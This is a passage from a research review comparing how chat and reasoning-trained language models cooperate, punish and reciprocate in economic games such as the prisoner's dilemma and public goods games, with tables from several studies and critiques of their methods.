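The dictator game also helps to interpret behaviour in the other games. A player in the prisoner's dilemma may defect from selfishness or because it expects its partner to defect. In the dictator game the partner makes no choice, so only selfishness applies. In that game, o1 gives away 42 points on average, nearly as much as GPT-4o, although it gives nothing in 16% of trials. Selfishness alone therefore does not explain why o1 usually refuses to give in the prisoner's dilemma, where the partner would receive twice as much.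 Either it expects defection, or it recognises a famous game and gives the textbook answer. Selfishness fits better for Qwen3-30B, whose average gift drops from 50 points to 10.

#### The reasoning versions' shared history

Li and Shirado assume that models from the same company have similar training data and architecture because they were released within months of each other. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and o1 that December, but it has not disclosed which base model o1 was built on, what demonstrations it was trained on or how its preference training differed. Google has not disclosed these details for its pair either. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 do share a base model, but their later training differed in several steps, as described earlier. The pattern is consistent across companies, so one firm's choice of data is unlikely to explain all of it. This consistency does not show which part of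 reasoning post-training is responsible, and the companies may well have copied more than one part from each other.

#### Punishment and the letter A

In three other games, the model can penalise unfair behaviour. In the ultimatum game, it names the smallest share of 100 points that it would accept, and rejecting an offer leaves both players with nothing. In second-party punishment, it has just given 50 points to a partner who gave nothing back, and it can give up 6 points to take 30 from that partner. In third-party punishment, it can do the same to someone who took points from a stranger.

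| Pair | Ultimatum, lowest acceptable offer | Second-party, punished (of 100) | Third-party, punished (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 10.0 → 6.8 | 13 → 4 | 98 → 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 9.2 → 7.6 | 100 → 74 | 100 → 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 10.0 → 21.9 | 90 → 79 | 95 → 100 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off → on | 27.5 → 21.2 | 96 → 57 | 100 → 59 |

Second-party punishment is the closest of these games to retaliation, and every reasoning version punishes less in it than its counterpart. A purely self-interested player would never punish, because no later round is announced in which the penalty could benefit it, but most reasoning versions still punish often. R1 never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, but "greed" describes its behaviour poorly, because it paid to punish a partner who had cheated it in 79 of 100 trials and paid to punish on a stranger's behalf in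 all 100.

In the games with two options, the cooperative or punishing choice was always Option A and always came first. A chat model that favoured A would therefore look both generous and willing to enforce norms, and a reasoning model without that bias would look less so. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose Option A in 396 of its 400 trials across the four games. This may reflect a real tendency to cooperate and to punish cheats, but a preference for the first option would produce almost the same record. Such a preference explains GPT-4o's results less well, because it chose A only 13 times in second-party punishment. Li and Shirado acknowledge that the order of the options could matter and recommend randomising it. The dictator game has no lettered options, so their order cannot explain the falls in giving there, but those falls are also smaller, especially for o1.

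### Ten rounds without notice

The single decisions cannot show reciprocity, so Li and Shirado also formed groups of four from GPT-4o and o1, in all five possible mixtures, and had them play ten rounds of the public goods game. They ran each mixture 100 times. The first prompt described one decision and said that future interaction was "uncertain". The players learned only after each round what the others had done and that they would play again with the same group.

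Groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 players earned 740. These figures must be gains over the 100 points that each player received every round, because a group that never contributed would finish with 4,000 points. Each contribution adds 100 points to the group's total and there are 40 chances to contribute, so the largest possible gain is also 4,000. The averages correspond to contribution rates of about 98% and 19%.

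In mixed groups, both models respond to the other players. GPT-4o starts by contributing about 95%, but contributes less and less when it plays with o1, and the decline is steeper in groups with more o1 players. o1 contributes somewhat more with GPT-4o than with copies of itself. In groups with two of each, contributions start at 57.5% and settle below 50%. The o1 players earn more than their GPT-4o partners at first, because they keep their points while others contribute, but this advantage shrinks as GPT-4o cuts back. GPT-4o is therefore not an unconditional cooperator, even though it cooperates almost perfectly with copies of itself.

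#### Was o1 short-sighted?

Li and Shirado conclude that reasoning led the models to favour immediate individual benefits. In the single-decision games, it is hard to call this short-sighted, because the prompts gave the models no reason to expect a later round.

The ten-round games provide a better test, though an imperfect one. In this public goods game, a lone defector gets 250 points, universal contribution pays 200 each and universal defection pays 100. Permanent retaliation can therefore sustain cooperation when the continuation probability is at least

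(250 − 200) / (250 − 100) = 1/3.

A player who considered every continuation probability equally likely would start with an estimate of 1/2. Laplace's rule of succession would raise it to 2/3 after one continuation and to 10/11 after nine. The lack of notice therefore only weakly justifies o1's play in the first round and barely justifies it by the fifth, yet its groups stay at about 20% throughout.

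However, the decision to contribute depends on how the partners will respond as well as on the estimate of future rounds. By the second round, an o1 player in a group of its own copies has usually seen most of the others keep their points. Contributing then loses the player 50 points and helps only if it persuades others to follow. A far-sighted player might try it, but if it has given up on the others, keeping its points is also a best response. The all-o1 groups may be stuck in a bad equilibrium that they entered in round one, when they knew least about the game. Telling the players from the start that the game repeats, and the probability that it continues after each round, would separate this explanation from short-sightedness.

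### The human experiment behind the title

Li and Shirado took their title from *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*, which David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak published in *Nature* in 2012. In a public goods game, people who decided quickly contributed more than those who decided slowly, and people forced to hurry contributed more than those told to wait. Rand and colleagues proposed that people cooperate out of an intuitive habit, learned in daily life where cooperation usually benefits them, and that reflection lets them notice when selfishness would benefit them more.

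Other researchers have had mixed success reproducing the effect. In 2017, 21 laboratories jointly repeated the time-pressure experiment. When they included all participants, they found almost no difference in contributions between those randomly told to hurry and those told to wait. When they excluded people who missed their time limit, as the original analysis had done, they found a gap of about 10 percentage points. About two thirds of those told to hurry had missed the limit. People who answer in time may differ from those who don't, for instance in how well they understand the game, so excluding the slow ones can create a gap even if hurrying has no effect. Rand has replied that an experiment in which most people ignored the deadline is a weak test of time pressure.

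The analogy between the human theory and language models is loose. The theory concerns one person in two states of mind, whereas GPT-4o and o1 are separate models. Comparing them is more like comparing quick people with slow people, which is the weakest form of the human evidence. If the original effect in humans is not real, the validity of the language model results is unaffected, but they lose their most intuitive explanation.

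### A public goods game with optional sanctions

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave models a way to enforce cooperation. They adapted a 2006 experiment in which people moved between two groups, one with sanctions and one without. Seven copies of a model play 15 rounds, each of which has three steps:

1. Every player joins either the sanctioning group or the sanction-free group for that round.
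2. Every player receives 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute. The game multiplies each group's pool by 1.6 and divides it equally among that group's members.
3. Members of the sanctioning group see one another's contributions and have 20 further tokens to spend. A token spent on a reward gives the recipient one token, and a token spent on punishment takes away three.

If everyone joins the same group and contributes everything, each player ends a round with 52 tokens. If nobody contributes or spends anything on sanctions, each ends with 40. Players see records of the last five rounds, but the researchers shuffle the players' ID numbers every round. A player can therefore punish someone for what they have just done, but cannot recognise that person in the next round. This rules out direct reciprocity between individuals across rounds, so players can respond to earlier rounds only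 by how they treat the group.

The table gives averages over all rounds. A free-rider is a player who contributes 5 tokens or fewer in a round.

| Model | Contribution (of 20) | Chose sanctions (%) | Free-riders (%) | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6 | 0 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9 | 0 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5 | 0 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5 | 0 | 48.1 |
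| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5 | 29.5 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100 | 0 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9 | 7.2 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6 | 51.4 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0 | 69.3 | 39.8 |

The four chat models contribute more than any of OpenAI's reasoning models. The people in the original experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average, about as much as Llama. None of these comparisons uses a matched pair. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3 without R1, and Llama without a reasoning-trained relative, so every reasoning model in the table comes from OpenAI. Among OpenAI's models, the contributions are about 14 tokens for chat and 10 for reasoning.

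#### Four patterns over time

The researchers sorted the models by how their contributions changed over time. All four chat models were "increasingly cooperative". OpenAI's o1-mini was "increasingly defecting", o3-mini at low and medium effort showed "no change", and o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort were "unstable". The "unstable" classification is the least certain, because both models in it had only one run due to cost, while the others had five.

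One o1-mini player shows how the decline can start, with punishment leading to the free-riding it is meant to discourage. The player joined the sanctioning group in round 1 and contributed 10 tokens, but punishments from the others left it with a loss of nearly 11 tokens. In round 2 it moved to the sanction-free group and contributed nothing. It later cited the loss as its reason for staying away from the sanctioning group.

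By round 4, an o1-preview player had left for a guaranteed 40 tokens a round. It then noticed that members of the other group who contributed fully and rewarded each other were earning more. It returned in round 8, contributed everything and began rewarding others, and it received 12 reward tokens that round and 19 the next. It made mistakes, such as announcing a full contribution in one round and then giving half, but it also succeeded in restoring cooperation, the kind of recovery that a long repeated game requires.

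#### Reasoning models that did cooperate

At medium effort, o3-mini cooperates steadily but only halfway. Its players all choose sanctions in every round, and most contributions are close to 10 tokens. The players in the published example describe 10 tokens as the group's norm and see no reason to change it. No player free-rides or tries to raise the norm.

At high effort, o3-mini comes close to GPT-4o's average contribution. Its players contribute at least 15 tokens in 66% of decisions, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. Average contributions rise across the three effort settings, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens. This is the opposite of what the paper's title suggests, although the high-effort average comes from one run. Payoffs fall as effort increases because the players punish more. They assign 88 punishment tokens for every 100 reward tokens at high effort, compared with 22 at low effort.

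That pattern also complicates the claim that reasoning models avoid enforcing norms. GPT-4o almost never punished, and Llama and DeepSeek-V3 punished about once for every 20 rewards. Relative to rewards, o1-mini and o3-mini at medium and high effort punished more than any of the chat models. This may be partly because they had more free-riders to punish. People in the original experiment punished more than they rewarded, but none of the models did.

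DeepSeek-V3 contributes 72% of its tokens in this game and never free-rides, whereas in Li and Shirado's comparison it cooperated in 3% of prisoner's dilemmas and 23% of public goods decisions. This game allows partial contributions, offers sanctions and makes clear to players that it will continue. The floor effect in Li and Shirado's comparison evidently came from the prompts and payoffs of those games, and R1 might also have behaved differently in this one.

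#### Changing the rules

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reran the game with Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini under several different settings. Llama contributed at least 86% of its tokens in every setting. o1-mini's contributions stayed low but varied. They fell from 27% to 7% when the multiplier rose from 1.6 to 2.5, even though a higher multiplier reduces the contributor's net loss and increases the group's gain. They rose to 50% when the researchers halved the initial tokens. When the researchers reworded the game as a community project, o1-mini's free-riding fell from 69% to 46% of decisions. Some of this variation is surely chance, since they ran each setting only once, but there is little sign that o1-mini was weighing costs and benefits.

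These experiments date from January to March 2025, and Li and Shirado's models come from 2024 and early 2025. Developers have since replaced most of these models several times, and the newer ones combine reasoning, preference training and practice at long tasks in different proportions. A pattern shared by o1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and R1 may come from how that generation was trained rather than from reasoning training itself.

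### Unstated goals and expectations of others

The prompts differ in whether they give the player a goal. CoopShift asks for the most points in the long run. Li and Shirado state no goal and describe good strategies as uncertain. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also state no goal, but when the model chooses a group, they ask it to "reason deeply about the best strategy". A model without a stated goal may adopt one from its training. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems rewards it for getting the highest score, and a game that counts points resembles such a problem. On this view, the reasoning models defect because they misread an open question as a request to maximise their own total, and adding a sentence about the group's welfare to the prompt might change their play.

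The models' stated reasons give this idea only partial support. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o label the justifications that players wrote for each decision. When choosing a group, the increasingly cooperative models cited maximising their payoff about as often as the increasingly defecting o1-mini (94.2% and 94.5% of the time). The justifications differed on how to get a high payoff. In 83% of cases, the cooperative models argued that their choice would foster cooperation, compared with 29% for o1-mini. Llama wrote that it expected its contributions to influence the others. The o1-mini player who moved to the sanction-free group wrote that the others were unlikely to contribute more without sanctions, so it might as well keep its tokens.

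The models' written reasons suggest that a reasoning model can share a chat model's goal but defect because it is pessimistic about its partners, though these reasons may be rationalisations and reflect what has already happened in each model's games. Evidence can correct pessimism, so an experimenter could test this explanation by pairing o1-mini with six players who contribute fully whatever it does, and then with six who contribute only if it contributed in the previous round. A player who wants to free-ride would exploit the first group and learn to cooperate with the second if enough rounds remained, whereas a player who defects out of pessimism should begin to contribute in both.

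## Matches against varied opponents: who retaliates and who forgives

In self-play, a model's record reflects both its own disposition and the behaviour of its copies. A scripted opponent follows the same rule whichever model it faces, so differences between models' records come from the models. Against a suitable range of opponents, a generally nice model cooperates with all, a generally selfish one cooperates with none, and a reciprocator cooperates with those that cooperate. An experimenter who knows the opponent's rule can also calculate what each way of playing would score, and so tell whether a model's refusal to cooperate raised or lowered its score.

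Early results with varied opponents seemed to conflict. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Fontana and colleagues in which early language models forgave more and retaliated less than people do. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) cites work by Akata and colleagues in which models punished defections quickly and were unforgiving. Later experiments have found both forgiving and unforgiving models.

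### Generous and extortionate opponents

In SODE's test of direct reciprocity, Jung and colleagues had five open models play the prisoner's dilemma against four scripted opponents, with 50 games of 30 rounds against each. They took the opponents from an earlier experiment with people. Each opponent cooperates with a probability that depends on the previous round. The table gives these probabilities (%).

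| Opponent | First round | After both cooperated | After only the model cooperated | After only the model defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 0 | 69.2 | 53.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild extortion | 0 | 85.7 | 78.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild generosity | 100 | 100 | 100 | 7.7 | 15.4 |
| Strong generosity | 100 | 100 | 100 | 18.2 | 36.4 |

The generous opponents never defect first, and they always cooperate after the model has cooperated. The extortionate ones open with a defection, always defect after the model has defected, and sometimes defect on a model that is cooperating. These probabilities determine what a model earns per round in the long run if it always makes the same choice:

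| Opponent | Model always cooperates: model, opponent | Model always defects: model, opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 1.91, 3.73 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Mild extortion | 2.54, 3.31 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Mild generosity | 3.00, 3.00 | 1.57, 0.86 |
| Strong generosity | 3.00, 3.00 | 2.23, 0.69 |

Constant cooperation earns the model more than constant defection against all four opponents. An extortioner, however, gains more from the model's cooperation than the model does. The strong extortioner gains three times as much, measured from the 1 point each would get if both defected. A player who cared only about its own score would still cooperate, while one who cared about fair treatment might refuse and accept a lower score. Cooperating with an extortioner is therefore not necessarily naive, although Jung and colleagues call it passive compliance.

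The first of their two measures is the gap between the cooperation rate against generous opponents and the rate against extortionate ones. The second is the drop after betrayal described earlier (the rate after CC minus the rate after CD). Players who always cooperate or always defect have a gap of 0. A strict tit-for-tat player would have a drop of 1 and a gap of about 0.89. The gap is less than 1 because tit-for-tat opens with cooperation and then copies an extortioner's occasional cooperation.

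| Model | Gap between opponents | Drop after betrayal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.53 | +0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 7B) | +0.33 | +0.47 |
| Olmo 3 Think (7B) | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| **Reasoning-trained average** | **+0.29** | **+0.49** |
| Gemma-3-12B | +0.07 | +0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| **Instruction-tuned average** | **−0.03** | **−0.07** |

Qwen3-8B responds to a betrayal almost as sharply as tit-for-tat does, whereas Llama cooperates more often after being exploited than after mutual cooperation.

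The group averages are weak evidence that reasoning training caused the difference. Olmo 3 Think barely distinguishes between the opponents, and Gemma, which is in the instruction-tuned group, scores higher than Olmo on both measures. The two reasoning models that do distinguish between them are both derived from Alibaba's Qwen models, so they may share a tendency that existed before either was trained to reason at length. The DeepSeek model was also trained to reason by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, and both instruction-tuned models have been through preference training. Testing Olmo 3 Think against the SFT and DPO checkpoints it was trained from, with the same four opponents, would be more informative than adding another model family.

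The options were always labeled C and D, as in most textbooks, with C meaning cooperate. A model with a fixed preference for one letter would score about 0 on both measures, as would a model that ignores its partner's behavior.

### The partner's reply

Jung and colleagues attribute the reasoning models' defections to short-sighted calculation, and they quote two examples from Qwen3-8B. In round 3 of one game, the model let *p* be the chance that its opponent would cooperate. Cooperating would earn 3*p* on average, and defecting would earn

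5*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 4*p* + 1.

Since 4*p* + 1 is greater than 3*p* for any *p*, the model defected. In round 14, it estimated from the record that *p* was about 0.5, compared 1.5 points for cooperating with 3 for defecting, and defected again.

The arithmetic is correct for a single round. The error is to use the same *p* on both sides when the game continues, because the opponent's later moves depend on what the model does now. Let *p*₁ be the long-run share of rounds in which the opponent cooperates if the model always cooperates, and *p*₂ the share if the model always defects. Constant cooperation is better when

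3*p*₁ > 4*p*₂ + 1.

For the strong extortioner, *p*₁ is 0.64 and *p*₂ is 0, so the comparison is 1.91 against 1. For the strongly generous opponent, *p*₁ is 1 and *p*₂ is 0.31, so the comparison is 3 against 2.23.

Cooperating can earn more than defecting within a few rounds. Suppose the model and the mild extortioner have both just defected. The extortioner will certainly defect again, so cooperating now earns the model 0 points instead of 1. But the extortioner will then cooperate with a probability of 78.6%, so cooperating a second time earns 2.36 points on average. Over the two rounds, the model can expect 2.36 points from cooperating and 2 from defecting. Against the strong extortioner, cooperating takes three rounds to earn more than defecting.

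The prompt announced exactly 30 rounds, so the model could have defended defection by backward induction, but neither quoted passage does so. The passages also can't be typical of all Qwen3-8B's play, because a model that always reasoned this way would defect against everyone, and Qwen3-8B has the largest gap between opponents of the five. (A reminder about the total score widened the gap further.)

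### Reputation and cooperative neighbours

The reasoning models also cooperated more selectively in two other SODE tests. In the first, each model played single rounds against strangers and saw a score summarising each stranger's past behaviour. The reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones, compared with 37 points for the instruction-tuned models. In the second, telling a model that future opponents would see its choice raised cooperation by 12 points among the reasoning models and 4 points among the instruction-tuned models.

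When the models had no information about the stranger, the reasoning group cooperated 60% of the time and the instruction-tuned group 20%. Li and Shirado found the reverse in single decisions, but Jung and colleagues included only ten such trials, so their result is weak evidence of a general difference.

In the second test, five copies of a model played ten-round matches against one another. The researchers either gave none of them special instructions or told two of the five to be patient, forgiving cooperators. These two raised cooperation among the other three by 14 points for Qwen3, 12 for DeepSeek and 1 for Olmo, but lowered it by 12 for Llama and 9 for Gemma. A reciprocator should cooperate more with more cooperative partners, and again only the two Qwen-derived models clearly did.

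### Lasting and changing partners

Tewolde and colleagues tested newer and larger models, and had every model play every other. The games were a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and a Traveler's dilemma, and each model was told to maximise its own points. In single rounds, the recent models almost always defected, with or without written reasoning. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time, though in the public goods game it contributed just 20% of the time or so.

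The lack of cooperation in single rounds therefore extends to models that answer without reasoning first. Training on written reasoning may still be the cause. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train most models on such data, including those that answer directly.

The researchers then gave the games an 80% chance of another round and showed the models the last three rounds. With their prisoner's dilemma payoffs (3, 2, 1 and 0), both tit-for-tat and permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least 50%. In one version, the partner stayed the same. In two others, the model met a new partner every round and saw that partner's recent games. The table gives average payoffs, rescaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

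| Setting | All six models | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single round | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Repeated, same partner | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| New partners, their past games shown | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| New partners, their earlier partners' games shown too | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

Playing repeatedly with the same partner recovers more than half of the possible gain, so the models that defect in single rounds can cooperate when a partner can reward or punish them. Gemini plays about equally well with and without written reasoning, and the differences are within the reported uncertainty.

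Models also benefit from cooperating with a lasting partner. Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which models that earn more become more common. The average score rose from 0.59 to 0.99 in repeated games but fell from 0.07 to 0.02 in single rounds. GPT-4o, the most generous model in single rounds, earned the least on average in the repeated games.

When partners changed, the models defected 80% to 100% of the time against someone who had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with someone who had just cooperated than with a newcomer who had no record, although a good record ought to inspire more trust than none. The models were therefore better at punishing a bad reputation than at rewarding a good one. Showing them more background lowered cooperation further, much like the effect of longer histories in *The Memory Curse*.

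### Tournaments with different game lengths

A model that cooperates only for the sake of future rounds should stop when few are likely to remain. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, tested this in prisoner's dilemma tournaments that mixed language models with ten classic strategies, including tit-for-tat, permanent retaliation and random play. Matches had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round, which the prompt included, and so lasted about 10, 4 or 1.3 rounds on average. After each of five phases, strategies with higher scores could gain copies and those with lower scores could lose them.

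By the thresholds derived earlier, cooperation is sustainable in the two longer games, where the chance of another round is 90% or 75%, but not in the shortest, where it is 25%. The table gives cooperation rates (%) for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. In each pair of letters, the model's own move comes first.

| Chance of ending | Model | Overall | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
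|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Gemini | 85.2 | 99.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 | 8.3 |
| 10% | GPT-4o mini | 87.6 | 99.2 | 15.5 | 33.3 | 8.9 |
| 25% | Gemini | 76.8 | 98.1 | 1.7 | 12.8 | 12.2 |
| 25% | GPT-4o mini | 87.1 | 99.5 | 18.5 | 55.9 | 16.0 |
| 75% | Gemini | 2.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | GPT-4o mini | 95.7 | 100 | 16.7 | – | – |

In the longest games, Gemini and GPT-4o mini have almost the same overall cooperation rate, and both nearly always continue mutual cooperation. They differ after a defection. Gemini almost always retaliates when exploited, and after exploiting a partner it returns to cooperation only a fifth of the time. GPT-4o mini more often keeps cooperating after being exploited, and it stops exploiting its partners sooner.

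When matches become very short, Gemini nearly stops cooperating, in line with the thresholds. GPT-4o mini cooperates even more and dies out after the second phase. One of its explanations mentions the 75% chance that the game will end, then argues for cooperation because it could build trust. Its cooperation is still conditional, since it retaliated in five of the six cases where a partner exploited it and the match continued.

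These response rates can change with the opponents. In a further tournament, Payne and Alloui-Cros removed most of the classic strategies and added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-4o mini's cooperation after being exploited rose from 15.5% to 47.3%, although the chance of a match ending after each round was again 10%. Claude cooperated 62.6% of the time in that situation and Gemini 9.1%. The rates are based only on the previous round, so they combine betrayals by a partner who had cooperated for ten rounds with those by a partner who constantly defects. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once, so chance could have influenced which opponents survived to later phases.

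Singh used a much wider field of 240 classic strategies, in games that lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. Language models reportedly did about as well as the best of these strategies, and were quick to cooperate but ready to retaliate. The evidence is thin, because the paper does not name the models and its table of retaliation and forgiveness rates covers only classic strategies. The abstract and the introduction also contradict each other on whether models adapt to a change of strategy faster or more slowly than people, and the study included only ten people.

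The table gives a payoff of 4.25 for models that cooperate 81.4% of the time, but a player with that cooperation rate can earn at most 0.814 × 3 + 0.186 × 5 = 3.37 points per round, even if the partner always cooperates. The table must use some other unit or contain an error.

### Twenty-five models and ten cooperation games

Felipe Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* covers 25 models from seven developers. Ten of its 38 games test cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. Sixteen models, mostly smaller ones, played each other, themselves and scripted strategies. The nine more advanced models played only scripted strategies, with one match against each strategy in each game. The prompt included the number of rounds, usually ten.

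The table gives cooperation rates (%) overall and by the partner's last move. The last column is the difference between the two conditional rates, in percentage points.

| Model | Overall | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8 | 68.5 | 5.1 | 63.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking | 39.3 | 67.9 | 3.7 | 64.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5 | 54.0 | 11.1 | 42.9 |
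| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 26.5 | 50.1 | 6.6 | 43.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 31.0 | 54.8 | 8.8 | 46.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.6 | 50.7 | 22.8 | 27.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.3 | 67.2 | 18.3 | 48.9 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9 | 14.3 | 22.2 | −7.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8 | 83.6 | 0.3 | 83.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 88.3 |

Thinking hardly changes Claude Haiku or Gemini 2.5 Flash, except that both become slightly less willing to cooperate after a defection. R1 cooperates more than V3 overall but discriminates less, because its extra cooperation goes to partners who have just defected. This contradicts both common views of reasoning models. Affonso labels only three of the 25 models as thinking models, but some of the others may also have had reasoning training.

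In Affonso's experiment, Llama 3.3 cooperated more after a defection than after cooperation, like the smaller Llama in SODE. Affonso randomised the letters and the order of the options, so a habit of choosing one letter cannot explain this result. But Llama 3.3 almost always contributed in *The Memory Curse* and in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game with sanctions, so how much it cooperates depends on the game and the prompt.

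These rates combine games in which cooperation means different things. In one prisoner's dilemma, the temptation payoff is 7, so players who take turns exploiting each other average 3.5 points, more than the 3 they would get from steady cooperation. The scores for conditional behaviour also take into account only the partner's last move. A tit-for-tat player would score 0 after a defection even though it forgives as soon as the partner cooperates again, so this rate measures tolerance of defection more than forgiveness.

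Over successive releases, the cooperation rate of OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. The rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% for version 2.0 to 56.8% for version 3. Both companies were improving their models' reasoning during this period, so better reasoning alone cannot determine whether cooperation rises or falls. Affonso found that a model's developer predicts its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability does.

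#### The announced last round

Because players know when the game ends, the last round shows whether they cooperate only to influence later play. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate falls from 54.1% in round 9 to 0% in round 10. The rate for GPT-4.1, which Affonso tested without a thinking mode, falls from 47.1% to 1.5%. Claude Opus 4.6's rate rises slightly, from 55.6% to 56.9%.

Affonso interprets the Claude result as cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that the model may not apply backward induction. A player that reciprocates without considering the future would also keep cooperating with a cooperative partner in round 10, the last round. Sorting the round 10 choices by the partner's move in round 9 would show whether Claude does this.

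### Teammates and rivals

Tonini and Galke tested three open models that have a reasoning mode, with six copies of one model in each tournament. In the first condition, every player met every other and tried to maximise its own score. In the second, two teams of three met only their rivals and tried to maximise the team's score. In the third, players met both teammates and rivals, and the prompt asked for high personal and team scores. Players could also leave a match early. The cooperation rates (%) were:

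| Model | Individual play | Rivals only | Teammates and rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22 | 23 | 32 |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21 | 13 | 43 |
| Cogito 14B | 50 | 59 | 55 |

Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperate most in the third condition, mainly because they cooperate more with teammates. Tonini and Galke compare this with a theory of human evolution in which repeated contact and competition between groups together produce more cooperation than either does alone.

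A simpler explanation is that the new goal removes the dilemma between teammates. Under the prompt's payoffs, a pair of teammates earns 6 points if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does. Cooperating therefore raises the team's total whatever the teammate chooses. A model that understands this should cooperate with a teammate without any reciprocity, once it knows its partner's identity, which the prompt hid in the first round of each match. Cogito distinguished least between teammates and rivals, and it answered questions about the game less accurately than the other two models.

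Rivalry between teams thus provides little evidence about retaliation or forgiveness. It does show that Qwen3 and Phi-4, whose cooperation is otherwise low, cooperate more when the instructions make a partner's score matter.

### Less cooperation, better discrimination

A model can cooperate less than another overall while distinguishing better between partners. In Affonso's games, Claude Haiku 4.5 with thinking cooperates 11 percentage points less than GPT-4o mini. The two respond almost identically when a partner cooperates, cooperating 67.9% and 67.2% of the time, but they differ after a defection, when Claude cooperates 3.7% of the time and GPT-4o mini 18.3%.

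This strictness becomes costly when a model plays a copy of itself. Suppose each player cooperates with probability *a* after its partner cooperated and *b* after its partner defected, and let *s* be the long-run cooperation rate. Then

*s* = *as* + *b*(1 − *s*), which gives *s* = *b* / (1 − *a* + *b*).

With Claude's rates, *s* is 0.037 / (0.321 + 0.037), or about 10%. With GPT-4o mini's, it is 0.183 / (0.328 + 0.183), or about 36%. The rates are averages over many games and opponents, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and do not predict any particular match. Neither model reliably returns cooperation, so two copies of either model will soon defect, and the Claude copies then take much longer to resume cooperating.

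When copies of one model play together and contribute little, as o1's did, they may be strict reciprocators or players who would exploit anyone. Matching them with steadily cooperative partners would show which, since only reciprocators would cooperate in return. SODE's generous opponents are close to such partners, and against them the reasoning models in Jung and colleagues' study mostly ended near mutual cooperation.

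## Prompt experiments: more or less reasoning with the weights unchanged

A reasoning-trained model has different weights from a chat model, and it also writes out its reasoning before it chooses. Either difference could lower cooperation. If writing out the reasoning is enough on its own, a chat model should cooperate less when a prompt makes it reason, and a reasoning model should cooperate more when it answers directly. Researchers can test both predictions without further training.

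### GPT-4o with added reasoning steps

Li and Shirado made GPT-4o reason at length in the single-decision public goods game described earlier. GPT-4o had to list a fixed number of reasoning steps and then state its choice. If the list had the wrong number of steps, the researchers asked again. They ran 100 trials for each number of steps.

GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time when it answered in a single step. With five or six steps, the rate fell by about 60%. More steps did not restore it, and at 15 steps it was 33%. In the same game, o1 contributed 20% of the time, so changing only the prompt closed 63 of the 76 percentage points between the two models.

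In a second test, the researchers showed GPT-4o its first answer and asked it to reflect, consider the outcomes and respond again. This cut cooperation by 57.7%, to roughly 41 trials in 100.

The reflection result is the weaker of the two. Asking a model to answer again may suggest that its first answer was wrong, and a model that starts near 100% can hardly change except by contributing less. If GPT-4o had picked at random the second time, it would have contributed in about 50 trials, and 41 is not clearly below that. The 33 contributions after 15 steps are clearly below it, so the longer reasoning did push GPT-4o towards keeping its points. A fairer test of reflection would also include a model that usually defects, such as DeepSeek-V3, to see whether reflection can make a model more generous.

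#### A goal that was not in the question

Li and Shirado reproduce one of the five-step plans. GPT-4o clarifies the objective, works through the consequences of cooperating and of defecting, and compares the outcomes. The fifth step is to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest".

The researchers' prompt states no goal, and GPT-4o wrote the steps itself. With self-interest as the aim, not contributing is the better choice, because contributing loses the player 50 points whatever the others do. If the fifth step had been to ensure the best result for the group, contributing would have been the better choice, because each contribution adds 100 points to the group's total.

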